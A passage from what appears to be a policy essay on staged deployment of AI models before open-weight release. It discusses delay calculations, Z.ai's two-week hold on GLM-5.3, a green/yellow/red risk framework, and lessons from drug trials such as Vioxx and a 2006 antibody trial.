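Two hosted stages before publication, with the same 95% chance of catching the flaw, would reduce the expected figure to about 177 million. This reduction is more than 100 times as large as for a hosted model, without a longer delay. If one model in 100 is flawed, the delay for each exposed user-day avoided falls from about 2,100 user-days for a hosted model to about 17. The one-year cutoff is arbitrary, and some users would switch to a newer model sooner, but the difference is large enough to remain despite considerable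 error.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues similarly that irreversibility makes every step before an open release more important. In practice, developers have often skipped this step. Casper and colleagues examined the published reports for 16 prominent open-weight models and found no mention of staged deployment in any of them. Some of the developers may have used stages without reporting it. Commey's release dates show how much the timing varies:

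- GPT-2's largest version: 264 days from announcement to published weights
- Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot: 11 days, with hosted access from the start
- Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss: the same day

GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent example of a release staged for safety. Its developer, Z.ai, announced in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*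 points out that Z.ai's restriction was therefore temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still control access to their strongest cyber models.

Two weeks is enough to find some flaws in a model, but probably not to protect the software that it can attack. In Commey's model, early access gives defenders a head start only if they finish deploying protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. At his baseline rate for attackers, a two-week window succeeds about 7% of the time if defenders need six months on average, and about 36% of the time if they need one month. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay before testing had finished, which looks more like a timetable than a decision based on results.

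Z.ai has since written a more general policy with Concordia AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into three zones. Green models can go straight to open release. Yellow models call for a restricted or staged release, for example through an API while the developer considers publishing the weights. Developers should hold back red models. Tse and colleagues accept that if a model turns out to be red after publication, nobody can reverse the release and the response has to come from the wider ecosystem, such as the sites that host copies.

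Hosted access can't fully imitate an open release, because people who download a model can retrain it and remove its safeguards. A developer can get closer by letting early users retrain the model on its servers. Casper and colleagues note that the developer would usually not want to restrict the training data, since the purpose is to see what people would do with the weights. A developer can also keep some of the model's layers on its servers and let users run the rest, but this slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it's small.

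### What medicines suggest

Drug trials are a well-known form of staged release. The US Food and Drug Administration says phase 1 typically involves 20 to 100 people, phase 2 up to several hundred, and phase 3 between 300 and 3,000. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000 has about a 74% chance of not appearing among 3,000 people, so some dangers become apparent only after approval.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. New safety problems led to official action on 71 of them, or 32%. The actions were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the agency's most serious kind) and 59 other safety communications. Even after staged trials, the agency often had to act on new safety problems, though it rarely withdrew a drug. The study has no comparison group of untested drugs, so it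 can't show how many withdrawals the trials prevented.

Differences in timing weaken the comparison with drugs. Among the drugs with a safety problem, the first official action typically came about four years after approval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on Anthropic's own platform for only about 14 months. A harm that takes years to notice might not be discovered until the company has retired the model and moved everyone to a successor with the same flaw.

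Some drug companies have also been slow to act on early evidence. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 patients found more heart attacks among people taking Merck's painkiller Vioxx than among those taking an older drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. It withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it than among those taking a placebo. By then, about 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx.

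A stage also has to last long enough for the harm to appear. In a 2006 trial in London, doctors gave an experimental antibody to six healthy volunteers, one about every ten minutes. The last volunteer received it before the first one's reaction revealed the danger, and all six became critically ill. European guidelines now call for longer gaps between dosing the first volunteers. An AI company would make the same mistake if it opened its model to a new group every hour.

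Drug trials are more reliable than an AI company's early access for two reasons. Phase 3 patients have the disease the drug is meant to treat, so they resemble later patients much more closely than vetted security staff resemble the general public. A drug company also can't decide for itself that the trials went well enough to start selling the drug.
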